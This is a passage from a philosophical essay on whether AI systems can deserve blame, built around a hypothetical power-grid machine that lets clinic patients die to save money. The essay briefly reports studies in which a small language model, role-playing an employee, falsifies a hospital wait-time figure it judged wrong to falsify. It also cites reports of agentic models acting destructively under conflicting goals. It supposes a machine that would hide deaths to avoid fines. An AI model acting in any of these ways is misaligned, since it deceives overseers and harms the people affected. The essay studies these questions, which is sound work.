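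Many machines learn in a similar way. During training, the grid machine might try a switching plan, calculate the cost and, if it was lower than expected, strengthen the settings that produced the plan. According to the reward theory, it would then have an intrinsic desire for low costs. It would have no desire for the patients to survive if their survival never affected the signal.

The theory fits some versions of the grid case badly. Engineers often turn off a system's learning before they put it to work. If that leaves the grid machine without a working reward system, it is unclear whether it still has any desires under the theory, even though it cuts costs as efficiently as before. The version with careful makers is also a problem, because they presumably rewarded only safe savings. Under the theory, their machine probably desires safe savings, but it chooses as if only the savings matter.

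The common theory handles both cases better, because it is based on what the machine is now disposed to do. Arpaly and Schroeder's principle about blame does not depend on their theory of desire, so a defender of machine blame can combine the principle with the common theory.

Other philosophers identify desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. This theory is the hardest for Altehenger and colleagues to accommodate. They say only that nobody has settled which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so machines might still have desires of this kind.

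### How a missing desire can explain a death

Arpaly and Schroeder say that an absence explains an outcome only if the missing thing would have made a difference in nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have gone. The absence of rain is a good explanation for this year's crop failure because rain could easily have come. The crops would also have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but nobody would explain the failure by the aliens' absence, because that could not easily have happened.

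By this test, Tesber's lack of a desire to avoid killing people does explain the man's death. Its designers could easily have given it that desire, or Tesber could have learned it in the right environment, and it would then have stopped or turned around.

The desire also has to be strong enough. Suppose that the grid machine had counted each death as a cost of w dollars. With 2.7 expected deaths and a saving of $40,000, it would have decided as follows:

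| Weight per death (w) | Cost of expected deaths (2.7 × w) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | Cut the power |
| $10,000 | $27,000 | Cut the power |
| $15,000 | $40,500 | Keep the power on |
| $1,000,000 | $2,700,000 | Keep the power on |

The machine would let the patients die if it valued each life below the break-even weight of about $14,800. If it valued each life at $10,000, it would have some concern for the patients but would still let them die. Altehenger and colleagues can still blame it, since they say in a footnote that they mean the absence of a *sufficiently strong* desire.

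An observer can also use the calculation to infer, from the decision alone, the most weight the machine could have given each death. If it had cut the power to save $4 million, that weight could have been as high as about $1.48 million. Because it did so to save $40,000, the weight was at most about $14,800. The less money it would have taken to save the patients, the stronger the evidence that the machine was indifferent to them.

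The grid machine also seems to pass the test of nearby worlds. The careless makers could have added a penalty for each death. The careful makers were trying to do something similar, and a slightly different training run might have succeeded.

Altehenger and colleagues use the same test to answer the objection that their view would make toddlers and rattlesnakes blameworthy. Toddlers and rattlesnakes also lack desires for what is right, but biology limits what they can want, so there are no nearby worlds in which they have the missing desire and act on it. If this reply fails, Altehenger and colleagues would accept that some animals and small children are blameworthy in the attributability sense.

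The test has some strange consequences. If two grid machines made the same decision for the same reason, but one had software its makers could easily have changed and the other had a design too rigid for them to change, only the first would be blameworthy. That difference seems to matter more for judging the makers. Under the test, some people whom Altehenger and colleagues want to blame may also not be blameworthy. They cite several philosophers who think people with psychopathy can be blameworthy in this sense, but a person's psychopathy might be as fixed as the limits on what a dog can want. It may be better to accept that a few animals are blameworthy than to rely on this test.

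### Is a weight of zero indifference?

A sceptic could say that the grid machine is not indifferent to the patients, because its program has no variable for them. The same is true of a thermostat, which people don't consider callous.

Whether a program is indifferent to deaths can't depend on whether it has a variable for them. A program that minimises "money + 0 × deaths" will make the same choice in every situation as one that minimises "money". If only the first were indifferent, an engineer could make the second indifferent by adding a term that never affects its choices.

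The important difference between the grid machine and the thermostat is that the grid machine predicted the deaths. But a prediction somewhere in the system might not be enough to call the machine indifferent. The forecast should also be available when the machine chooses. If one component forecasts deaths and sends the figures to a safety office but not to the component that chooses the plan, the machine is more like a company in which one department knows about a danger and another decides without knowing about it. Engineers could test whether the planner has the forecast by setting it to count each predicted death as a cost of $15,000 and running the decision again. If the power then stays on, and the engineers added no new connection to the forecast, the planner already had the information and gave it no weight.

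Human indifference is often just an absence of concern too. A man who notices someone bleeding in the street and walks past unmoved is indifferent, even if he never considered the stranger's life and valued it at zero. So the fact that the grid machine merely lacks a concern is not a good reason to deny that it is indifferent.

A better reason would be that the machine cannot care about anything. Shoemaker holds that caring is a disposition to have certain emotions. If he is right and the machine has no emotions, it doesn't care about money any more than it cares about the patients, and we learn very little by calling it indifferent to them. Altehenger and colleagues avoid this problem by following Arpaly and Schroeder, who hold that caring about something is desiring it for its own sake. They admit that this account is controversial and that they cannot fully defend it. Much of their case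 depends on the account, because it is far easier to show that a machine has goals than that it has emotions.

### Companies as a model for machines

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) starts from organisations, which people already hold responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this gap.

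He argues that companies and states are real agents because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour without attributing beliefs and goals to them. A company is in effect an artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. But agency is not enough for responsibility, and neither is the wish to fill a gap. List sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

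- **Moral agency:** the agent can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

Some companies can meet these conditions. They have ethics committees and compliance departments that judge what the company may do, and procedures for acting on those judgements. Outsiders can challenge a company's decision with moral reasons and ask the company to justify it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such an agent "conversable".

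List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet the same conditions. Engineers could program moral constraints into it, or train it on a large set of moral decisions so that it learns to judge new cases. Constraints are easier to check in advance, but writing down all of morality as rules is extremely difficult. Training may reproduce human judgement more closely, but the reliability of the result is harder to verify.

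The grid machine would fail List's test. It had the relevant information and controlled the switches, but it never judges whether anything is right or wrong. Suppose its makers add a component that makes moral judgements, which the planner can follow and usually does. The component judges that cutting off the clinic would be wrong, but the planner does it anyway to save $40,000. The new machine, like a company whose directors overrule their own safety committee, could meet all three conditions.

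List therefore disagrees with Altehenger and colleagues, who think the original machine's lack of concern is enough to make it blameworthy. On his view, a machine with no capacity for moral judgement is not fit to be held responsible, however badly it behaves. This has the odd result that makers could protect a machine from blame by building it without that capacity. People accept a similar result for animals, though, and on List's view the makers can still be responsible for designing the machine that way.

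List acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with companies. A company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its members can, and a machine has no human members. He replies that the whole system's ability to respond is what matters, and that different mechanisms could make this possible. That is a fair reply to the claim that machines could never be responsible, but if the mechanisms can differ, the existence of responsible companies is only weak evidence that a responsible machine can be built. Critics also dispute whether companies can feel guilt.

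In 2021 List said that existing AI systems did not yet meet his conditions. Language models can now give moral reasons for a decision and change a plan when someone objects, so they have at least the outward form of conversability. List also proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. A regulator could accept that criticism and still agree with List that a machine could in principle be responsible.

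### Responsible in some senses

People who disagree about the grid machine may partly have different kinds of responsibility in mind. Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) uses Watson's and Shoemaker's distinctions to ask how people can and cannot hold machines responsible. A machine might then be responsible in one sense but not another, without having everything that a responsible adult has.

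Altehenger and colleagues argue that a machine can be responsible in the attributability sense, and they leave answerability aside. They report that Tigard has argued elsewhere that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense, and they cite him for the view that a machine "not caring" is only a metaphor. The original grid machine fits the attributability view better, while a system that could explain and revise its decisions would fit Tigard's.

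Tigard also considers holding machines accountable by sanctioning them, though he thinks this is less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. He admits that his view departs from the fuller responsibility that people ascribe to one another. An engineer who penalises the grid machine during retraining could be holding it responsible in Tigard's sense, but many philosophers would say the engineer is only correcting it.

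T. M. Scanlon's theory of blame in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) suggests another limit. Scanlon treats blame as a response to an impaired relationship. If a friend betrays you, you may stop confiding in them or taking pleasure in their success, because their attitude towards you has changed what your friendship can be. Strangers also have a basic moral relationship, in which each owes the other a certain regard.

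A city that stops relying on the grid machine changes its relationship with it in some sense, as people do when they stop relying on an unsafe bridge. Scanlon's kind of blame requires more: the machine must be capable of a relationship of mutual regard. The original grid machine probably isn't, so it would have no moral relationship with the patients to impair. A machine that could recognise their claims but ignored them would be a better candidate for blame.

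### Is this blame or just a low grade?

Someone could accept all of this and object that it is only what Smart called dispraise. On this view, the grid machine gets a low moral grade, just as a bad apple gets a low grade for taste, and calling this "blame" adds nothing.

This is largely true of Floridi and Sanders's view, because their threshold applies to what a machine does, but it is not true of Altehenger and colleagues' view. Suppose another grid machine counts each death as a cost of $1 million. A faulty sensor reports that the clinic's backup generator is running, so the machine estimates only a 0.1% chance that the three patients will die. That is 0.003 expected deaths, at a cost of $3,000, so the machine cuts the power to save $40,000. All three patients die. Both machines did the same thing with the same result, but only the original machine showed a lack of concern. A machine that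 gives lives no weight might also keep the clinic's power on because that is cheaper. Its conduct would be harmless, but its motives would be no better than the original machine's.

This view judges motives as well as conduct. The sceptic can reply that giving a machine's goals a low grade still falls short of blaming it. Altehenger and colleagues would answer that "ruthless" is not a neutral description, and that disapproval of a ruthless agent is fitting whether its ruthlessness came from a bad childhood or from evil neuroscientists. They think the same holds if it came from a programmer's choices, though critics argue that a machine's engineered desires are not its own.

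Their answer is convincing as long as the word really applies. A bad apple has no attitude towards the person who eats it, but the grid machine's choices depend on how much other people's lives count. When we criticise a human manager for the same pattern of choices, we are doing more than grading the manager's usefulness. If having some desires and lacking others is enough for a quality of will, the machine is open to the same criticism.

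Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that blaming AI systems can serve many of the important functions of blaming humans. By calling the grid machine ruthless, the families could protest against what it did, show that they value the patients' lives, and start a discussion with others about how such machines should treat people. The protest might make sense even if the machine never learned of it. But these benefits would not make the blame apt, and the families could protest against the makers' choices instead.

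Altehenger and colleagues make a good case that we can call the machine callous and disapprove of it, provided that caring about something is just desiring it. This disapproval is blame in a broad sense, since it is a critical response to indifference. They don't try to show that anyone should resent the machine. They note that Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King go further, arguing that some decision-making algorithms show too little concern for certain groups and that it can be appropriate to resent those algorithms. But the original grid machine can't recognise the demand for goodwill that Strawson said underlies resentment, let alone accept it.

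## Must the target of blame understand it and be able to answer?

People can call the grid machine callous whether or not it understands the criticism. Many philosophers think resentment is different, because people who resent someone are in effect addressing them. If they are right, resenting the grid machine is somewhat misplaced, because it can't understand the complaint.

### The argument from moral address

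Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, sets out the argument and credits versions of it to Watson, Shoemaker and the philosopher Stephen Darwall. It has five steps:

1. A morally responsible agent is a suitable target of blame.
2. Blame, in the form of resentment or indignation, is a message addressed to the wrongdoer.
3. An agent is a suitable recipient of a message only if it can respond in the way the message calls for.
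4. Resentment calls for a sincere acknowledgement of fault, which usually means feeling guilty, apologising and making amends.
5. Only an agent that can appreciate moral considerations can respond like that.

A responsible agent must therefore be able to appreciate moral considerations. The grid machine can't, so on this argument it isn't responsible and resenting it makes no sense.

Macnamara explains addressed messages with the example of a parent telling the children to clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms instead, the parent hasn't got what they asked for. In the same way, if the grid company apologises and pays compensation, families who resent the machine still have no acknowledgement from it.

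Defenders of the argument disagree about what kind of message resentment is. Watson and Darwall treat it as a demand, so the target must be able to recognise the blamer's authority to make it. Shoemaker thinks resentment is also an invitation to feel what the victim feels. R. Jay Wallace reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise, that resentment includes a readiness to sanction the wrongdoer.

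Scanlon objects that people often keep their resentment to themselves, and a private feeling communicates nothing. Macnamara replies that a message can exist before anyone sends it, as a "No Trespassing" sign does while it is still in the garage. On this account, resentment is a message because its function is to make wrongdoers feel guilty and apologise. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts did this, which is partly why there are hearts today. Similarly, past resentment made wrongdoers feel guilty, and their apologies repaired relationships and held communities together. Those communities raised children who cared about morality and could therefore feel resentment themselves. Macnamara admits that there is no direct experimental evidence that resentful faces make people feel guilty.

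Even if resentment has this function, it might still be apt when it can't perform it, just as a smoke alarm in an empty house can correctly signal a fire without warning anyone. The families' resentment couldn't make the grid machine feel guilty, but it might still represent the machine correctly, unless Strabbing is right about what resentment includes.

### Three ways to understand a wrong

A machine could understand wrongdoing in a thin sense without being able to understand blame. Suppose the grid machine has a component that labels plans as wrong, like the one added to meet List's conditions, but the planner never uses the labels. This machine can classify acts as wrong, but it doesn't treat their wrongness as a reason not to do them.

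Suppose engineers make the planner reject any plan with that label, even when it is the cheapest. A plan's wrongness now counts against it. But the machine may treat the label like a voltage limit, as a constraint unrelated to anyone in particular.

To recognise a patient's standing to complain, the machine would have to treat the patient as someone it owes something to. For example, a patient can agree to a ten-minute interruption, but a stranger can't agree to it on the patient's behalf. A machine that recognised standing would respond differently to the patient's message and the stranger's. After a death, it would treat the family as entitled to an explanation, not just as another source of questions.

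The argument from moral address, at least in Watson's and Darwall's versions, requires this ability to recognise standing. An agent without it could learn from someone's resentment that the person is angry, but couldn't take the resentment as a complaint. The original grid machine can't even classify the clinic plan as wrong.

### The psychopath comparison

Some philosophers compare robots that follow rules without emotion to psychopaths. The comparison is imperfect because psychopaths are conscious human beings, but it is useful because they can plan and reason, and philosophers have argued at length about whether they understand morality well enough to deserve blame. The psychopath in these arguments is usually an idealised figure who is generally rational but can't see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it.

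In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2014) reviews the evidence on what real psychopaths know. Children as young as three can tell moral rules from conventional ones. They think talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. In a small sample of prisoners, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths didn't draw this distinction reliably. They tended to call every violation wrong whatever the authorities said, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed.

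Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later removed that incentive by telling participants that exactly half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. Psychopathy then made no overall difference to how accurately people sorted the acts, and the team concluded that psychopaths have normal moral knowledge. Levy disagrees because the task asked people to predict what most others would think. An anthropologist can learn to predict a community's moral verdicts very well without accepting any of them. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, which fits Levy's interpretation.

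Levy holds that how much blame an act deserves depends partly on the reasons the agent ignored. Most people who hurt someone for money ignore a moral reason, the victim's distress, whereas a psychopath ignores a rule that other people happen to accept. Levy also cites evidence that some psychopaths have trouble imagining their own past and future, so they may not understand what it is to have plans for a life or what a person loses by being killed. In earlier work Levy held that psychopaths are not morally responsible, but in the 2014 paper Levy argues mainly that they deserve much less blame than other offenders, and that some may deserve none.

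By this standard, the grid machine deserves little or no blame. It predicts deaths accurately, but "death" in its forecast may be only a quantity, with no connection to the patients' plans or anything else they would lose. *Indifference as excuse* (2023) defends a more general claim, that the more wrongdoers act from indifference, the less they deserve interpersonal blame. This is the opposite of the principle that Altehenger and colleagues used to blame the self-driving taxi. If it is right, resentment toward the grid machine is inappropriate because of the same zero weight that makes the machine seem callous.

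Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, defends resentment of psychopaths. Imagine that two people injure you to get something they want, without considering whether this is justified. The first could have recognised that it was wrong, but the second is a psychopath and could not. Both foresaw the injury and acted for the same reasons, so Talbert sees no good ground for resenting only the first. The first person's ability to understand morality made no difference to what they did, because they never used it.

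Talbert is replying to the philosopher Dana Nelkin, who thinks psychopaths fail to respect others without disrespecting them. Nelkin borrows Watson's example of a simple creature called Psychlops, which can judge that something is tasty and work out how to get it, but cares about nothing else. If Psychlops eats you, it has acted as though your death doesn't matter, but Watson says it is too simple to be malicious. Talbert answers that psychopaths are much more like other people than Psychlops is. They weigh many kinds of reasons, live among others as colleagues and relatives, and can deliberately set themselves against someone else's interests.

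The grid machine is more like Psychlops. It plans in sophisticated ways, but it counts only one consideration in favour of a plan and takes no part in social life. Talbert's argument would apply better to an agent that ran all the city's services, balanced many goals and negotiated with residents and unions, but still gave their lives no weight.

### Blame as protest

According to Macnamara, Talbert argued in 2012 that people can blame someone without seeking a response from them. They may be protesting to affirm their own moral standing, with no hope of changing the wrongdoer's mind. Angela Smith also treats blame as a kind of protest. She thinks people who blame long-dead slaveholders want the living to keep acknowledging what the slaveholders did.

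Macnamara replies that a person's aim in using something can differ from its function. A stapler used to hold a door open is still for fastening papers. Macnamara also argues that people don't usually decide to feel resentment in order to achieve something, so their aims can't determine what the feeling is for. These replies show that protest and moral address are compatible, but not that protest is inappropriate when the wrongdoer can't respond.

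On the protest view, the families could blame the grid machine even though it will never understand them. The slaveholder example doesn't fully support this, because the slaveholders could have understood the complaint when they were alive. On Smith's account, people protest against a claim implicit in the wrongdoer's conduct, such as the claim that the victim doesn't count. It makes no sense to protest against a landslide, because a landslide doesn't treat its victims as unimportant. The machine's decision did depend on giving the patients no weight, so it comes closer than a landslide to expressing such a claim. But if expressing a claim about someone's moral status requires some grasp of what moral status is, the machine's decision doesn't express one.

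### What language models understand

Language models are better candidates than the grid machine, because they can explain why an act was wrong, apologise for it and change course. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on 12 moral scenarios from published datasets. The models and a group of laypeople had to do five things:

- pick out the morally relevant features
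- weigh them
- explain why they mattered
- reach a conclusion
- identify any further information they needed

A separate group of 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task, and each did better on at least one.

Published scenarios may be in a model's training data, and they usually leave out irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant and irrelevant details, and recruited 586 people to compare the answers. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than laypeople at picking out the relevant details. Professional philosophers did no better than the laypeople.

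The differences were modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its estimate implies that people would prefer its answer to the layperson's about 41% of the time. The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than these six, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would do.

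A model that gives a good answer may be imitating moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, call the facsimile problem. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that moral competence means producing appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. One test is to change the details of a case. If someone lies to their spouse, a competent model should consider whether the lie was to hide a surprise party, which matters morally, and ignore whether it was told on a Monday or a Tuesday, which doesn't. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

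In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. They found that the evaluations focused mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. Levy's anthropologist could pass a test like that.

### Whether models act on what they judge

An agent that treats wrongness as a reason should act differently because of it, at least sometimes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this with 248 scenarios in which a character has something to gain by breaking a moral norm. In one, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. If the figure is below 30, the hospital will get a bonus that will pay for three jobs, including Dana's. The experimenter asked a model which option Dana should choose, and separately told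 the model that it was Dana and had to choose.

A small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, it usually took an action it had judged wrong. It did this less often in matching scenarios without the pressure.

The model could reason before giving its judgement but had to choose an action immediately, by replying with a single letter. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from comparing a considered answer with a quick one. The matching scenarios used the same format, though, so the format alone doesn't explain the effect of pressure. When the experimenter let the model reason about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its own judgement.

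Training also made a difference. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the mismatch, but Tulu 3, which another organisation trained from the same underlying model, showed no detectable mismatch. Language models therefore do not inevitably fail to act on their moral judgements, although all the models in this study were small. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. In stress tests, models that did well on tests of moral judgement could still act destructively when given conflicting goals or put under social pressure.

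Reblitz-Richardson's last experiment, which is relevant to whether models recognise people's standing, used cases in which following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning beforehand still moved OLMo-3 and another model, GPT-OSS-20B, towards following the rule. They seem to have treated the rule as a reason, but showed little sign of recognising the claim of the person it was hurting. Levy's psychopath has a similar limitation, since someone who can't see what makes a humane rule right sees both it and a cruel rule as merely rules. Many human officials also follow harmful rules, and people blame them for it because they assume the officials could see the harm and object.

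### Self-reports and apologies

Someone who apologises properly has to know something about what they did and why. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared what ten models from 2024 and 2025 reported about their values with the choices they made. The models first completed a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as benevolence, power and security. They then answered multiple-choice questions about what to do in situations drawn from 3,000 Reddit posts, where each option expressed a different value. The full set had 15,000 questions. The researchers also gave 47 people the same questionnaire and a sample of the scenarios.

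The average correlation between reported values and choices was 0.32 for the models, which means that reported values accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in choices. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41, and nobody concludes that people are exempt from blame. The choices were also answers to hypothetical questions. The questionnaire covered general priorities, so a model could describe its values badly and still explain a particular decision correctly, or the other way round.

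Suppose the grid machine has a language model that answers the public, and it apologises to a bereaved relative. Engineers could run three checks to help distinguish a real apology from an imitation. They could send it the same complaint about a power cut caused by a storm. If it accepted blame for that too, it would be responding to anger, not to its own conduct. They could compare its explanation with the machine's records. If it said it had underestimated the danger, that would be false, because its forecast was accurate. And they could see whether the machine later protected a care home when nobody was watching and the saving was much larger.

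A promise to do better also has to affect what the machine does later. If the language model keeps no record of the conversation and has no influence over the switches, its promise can't affect what the machine does. Engineers might read the complaint and retrain the planner, but then they would be the ones keeping the promise.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't make commitments at all. Keshet describes them as systems that map inputs to probable outputs, without being guided by reasons or owning the outputs as commitments. But describing the mechanism doesn't settle whether reasons guide the outputs. If a system's conduct changed whenever the morally relevant facts changed, but not when only the wording did, it would be hard to maintain that reasons played no part. Keshet's point about ownership is harder to answer by testing conduct, because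 a system could reliably keep its promises without regarding them as its own.

Passing all these tests would not be enough for Macnamara, who thinks an agent must be able to feel guilt, which may require sentience. Failing them would not show that a model is exempt from blame either. A person who apologises insincerely is still open to blame because they were capable of meaning it. Likewise, a model's insincere apologies would exempt it only if it were incapable of sincere ones.

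### Is it enough to respond to correction?

Gogoshin, in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, thinks philosophers require more understanding from an agent than people ordinarily do when they praise or blame. People can't see each other's motives, and their reports of their own are unreliable, so they mostly respond to behaviour. When someone keeps a promise, for instance, others rarely ask whether they did it out of respect or to impress their friends.

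Gogoshin argues that blame works largely by conditioning. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. Breaking the promise is wrong whether or not the friend resents it, but the resentment stings, which gives the man another motive to keep his promises in future. If blame works this way, participants in the practice only need to be able to follow moral norms reliably. A robot that could do so would then be morally responsible and belong to the moral community, whatever its inner workings. Designers could build robots that learn from people's disapproval.

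The original grid machine would not qualify for blame, because it doesn't reliably follow moral norms. Gogoshin thinks that even adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that responsibility requires. If engineers retrained the machine to count each death as a cost of $1 million, it would behave much better and might qualify. Awkwardly, this makes the machine a candidate for blame only once it rarely does anything blameworthy.

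Gogoshin concedes that robots can't feel guilty, so blaming them might create a "blame vacuum" that leaves victims unsatisfied and encourages scapegoating. A convincing performance of remorse might satisfy some victims. For the rest, Gogoshin proposes institutions that would make amends on behalf of human or robot wrongdoers who can't. Gogoshin also rejects the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, so responsibility on this view is weaker than the kind many people have in mind when they resent someone.

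Critics can accept much of this and reply that correcting an agent is not yet blaming it. Engineers can correct the grid machine's decision by giving deaths enough weight that it keeps the clinic's power on, without thinking the machine did anything wrong. Parents likewise stop a two-year-old from biting long before the child can understand why biting is wrong. According to *What's the Point of Blame* (2017), the point of blaming someone directly is to bring their moral understanding closer to the blamer's, and behaviour can change without that.

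Gogoshin could reply that people can only infer one another's moral understanding from behaviour. That is true, but they still care whether the understanding is there. A victim who discovers that an offender rehearsed an apology only to get parole will probably feel cheated, even if the offender never commits another crime. Behaviour can also be good evidence of understanding in the right circumstances. Suppose a machine that has learned from disapproval must decide whether to keep a clinic's power on. Its operators will be angry if it does, and if it cuts the power and patients die, nobody will ever find out. If the machine has learned only to avoid disapproval, it will cut the power. If it keeps the power on, and chooses similarly in many different cases of this kind, that is some evidence that it has learned what the families were complaining about.

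## Must the target of blame be able to suffer or lose something?

A machine could understand the families' complaint, answer it truthfully and change its conduct without feeling anything. Many people would think it a mistake to blame such a machine. Some might think a responsible agent has to be conscious, others that it has to be open to punishment or that something has to matter to it.

Being conscious and being able to suffer or lose something are separate requirements. A being that saw colours and heard sounds but never felt pleasure or pain would be conscious, but prison would be no hardship to it. The grid machine may have no experiences at all, yet a fine charged to its budget by the city would set back its only goal.

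### Does moral understanding require feeling?

Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, describes agents as intentional beings that perform acts. A tree is not an agent, because its leaves don't grow through any act of its own. Dogs and people both perform acts, but Himma thinks only people can deliberate on reasons. According to Semler (2025), Himma also holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If so, a machine without consciousness can't be a moral agent.

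The grid machine compares switching plans and picks one. If that counts as deliberation, then deliberation doesn't require consciousness. If only conscious weighing counts, the machine doesn't deliberate, but Himma would still have to explain why doing the same work unconsciously rules out responsibility. The contrast with humans is also less clear than it seems, because experiments reviewed in *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) suggest that human behaviour depends much less on conscious reasoning than traditional theories of responsibility assume. Semler argues that moral agency is possible without consciousness.

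In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) gives a more specific reason for thinking that a moral agent must have feelings. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, but would never feel guilt, empathy or pleasure. Véliz thinks we can imagine such a creature but can't make sense of it as a moral agent. She thinks current algorithms are like moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform.

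Véliz's argument is about sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. When people realise that they might injure someone, they flinch because they remember what pain is like. Even someone who has never given birth can want to relieve the pain of labour, because they have felt other pain. A creature that has never felt anything has no such memory. If a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason.

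Véliz says that for a machine that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. If she is right, engineers who raised the grid machine's weight per death from zero to $1 million would make it much safer but would not bring it any closer to understanding what is bad about the deaths.

The argument is most convincing when the wrong is causing pain. But some of the clinic's patients may have been unconscious and died without feeling anything, and it was still wrong to cut off their power. Véliz could reply that they lost years of life they would have enjoyed, and that only a creature with feelings can understand that loss. This reply works less well for other wrongs, such as breaking a promise to someone who has since died. The promise can still be binding, although breaking it will never cause that person any pain.

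Véliz also claims more broadly that entities without feelings can't value anything and so can't act for moral reasons. Like Altehenger and colleagues, she draws on Nomy Arpaly's work, but she reaches the opposite conclusion about machines. They disagree partly about whether caring requires emotion or only desire. The zombie example doesn't settle this, because anyone who thinks desire is enough will say that a moral zombie cares about its friends in its own way.

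Véliz considers the objection that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. One of her replies is that algorithms follow instructions, which are only stand-ins for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, but vaccinating a child is right even if the child cries. The programmer could add an exception, but the machine would still fail in some new case. This is a good argument against relying on a short list of rules, but current language models easily handle exceptions like this one without anyone having to write them down.

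She also replies that blaming algorithms would let their makers escape blame. That may be a good reason not to start blaming them, but it doesn't show that the blame would misrepresent the machine.

### Blame without punishment

Sparrow argued that blaming a machine is never fitting, because blame goes with punishment and only something that can suffer can be punished. Véliz agrees with him about punishment, saying that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging" because losing freedom is a punishment only for someone who values it.

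Yet courts punish companies, which have no feelings. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) recalls the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which left eleven workers missing and presumed dead. BP, which ran the rig, pleaded guilty to several counts of manslaughter and agreed to pay $4.5 billion in fines. The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall thinks that nobody can properly blame a company, but that the law may still punish one. In *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, a 2021 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, she says that a company's punishment needs only to be likely to deter, whereas human adults have to be guilty before they are punished.

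Sparrow could answer that a fine on a company hurts its managers and shareholders, who can suffer. The grid machine is a clearer example. Suppose the city deducts a fine of F dollars from the machine's budget whenever one of the machine's decisions kills people, and the machine includes this fine in its calculations. It predicts a 90% chance of deaths at the clinic if it cuts the power, so the expected fine for doing so is 0.9F. It will keep the power on if 0.9F is greater than $40,000, which means F must be above about $44,400, so a fine of $50,000 would have saved all three patients.

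The fine works without making the machine suffer, but the machine treats it as a price and would cut the power if it found a way to hide the deaths. People who think punishment is for deterrence can call the fine a punishment, but those who think punishment is meant to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve will call it only an incentive, and on their view Sparrow's claim about suffering seems right.

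Even so, blame doesn't always go with punishment. Shoemaker describes a coach who blames the players for a poor performance and an exhausted mother who blames her son, without anger, for doing the same wrong thing again. Neither has to think anyone deserves to suffer. Altehenger and colleagues say Sparrow is mainly concerned with whether AI systems can deserve punishment. Even if he has shown that they can't, other kinds of blame may still fit them.

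Sparrow's argument also gives the wrong answer about some human beings. Suppose a human controller cuts off the clinic to save $40,000. He is dying, has no family or reputation to lose, and knows that no court will try him in time. He fears no penalty, and none would change anything he cares about. Nobody would think him less blameworthy for that. But Sparrow could reply that the controller can still feel pain, so he is the kind of being that people can punish.

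Suppose illness has left a second controller unable to feel pain, distress or disappointment. She remembers what those feelings were like, understands what the patients stand to lose, and cuts the power anyway. If blame required the capacity to suffer, she could not be blamed, which is very hard to believe.

Véliz can agree that the second controller is blameworthy, because the controller learned what suffering is before she fell ill. So the example counts against Sparrow's premise but not against the claim that moral understanding comes from experience. Testing that claim would require a human being who had never felt anything, and there are no clear cases. People's intuitions about an imaginary person like this are probably no more reliable than their intuitions about machines.

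### Having something at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't "give a damn". He was writing about language, and argued that only a being that cares about who it is can care about guilt, self-respect, or life and death. A being without such cares, he argued, can't fully understand what it reads.

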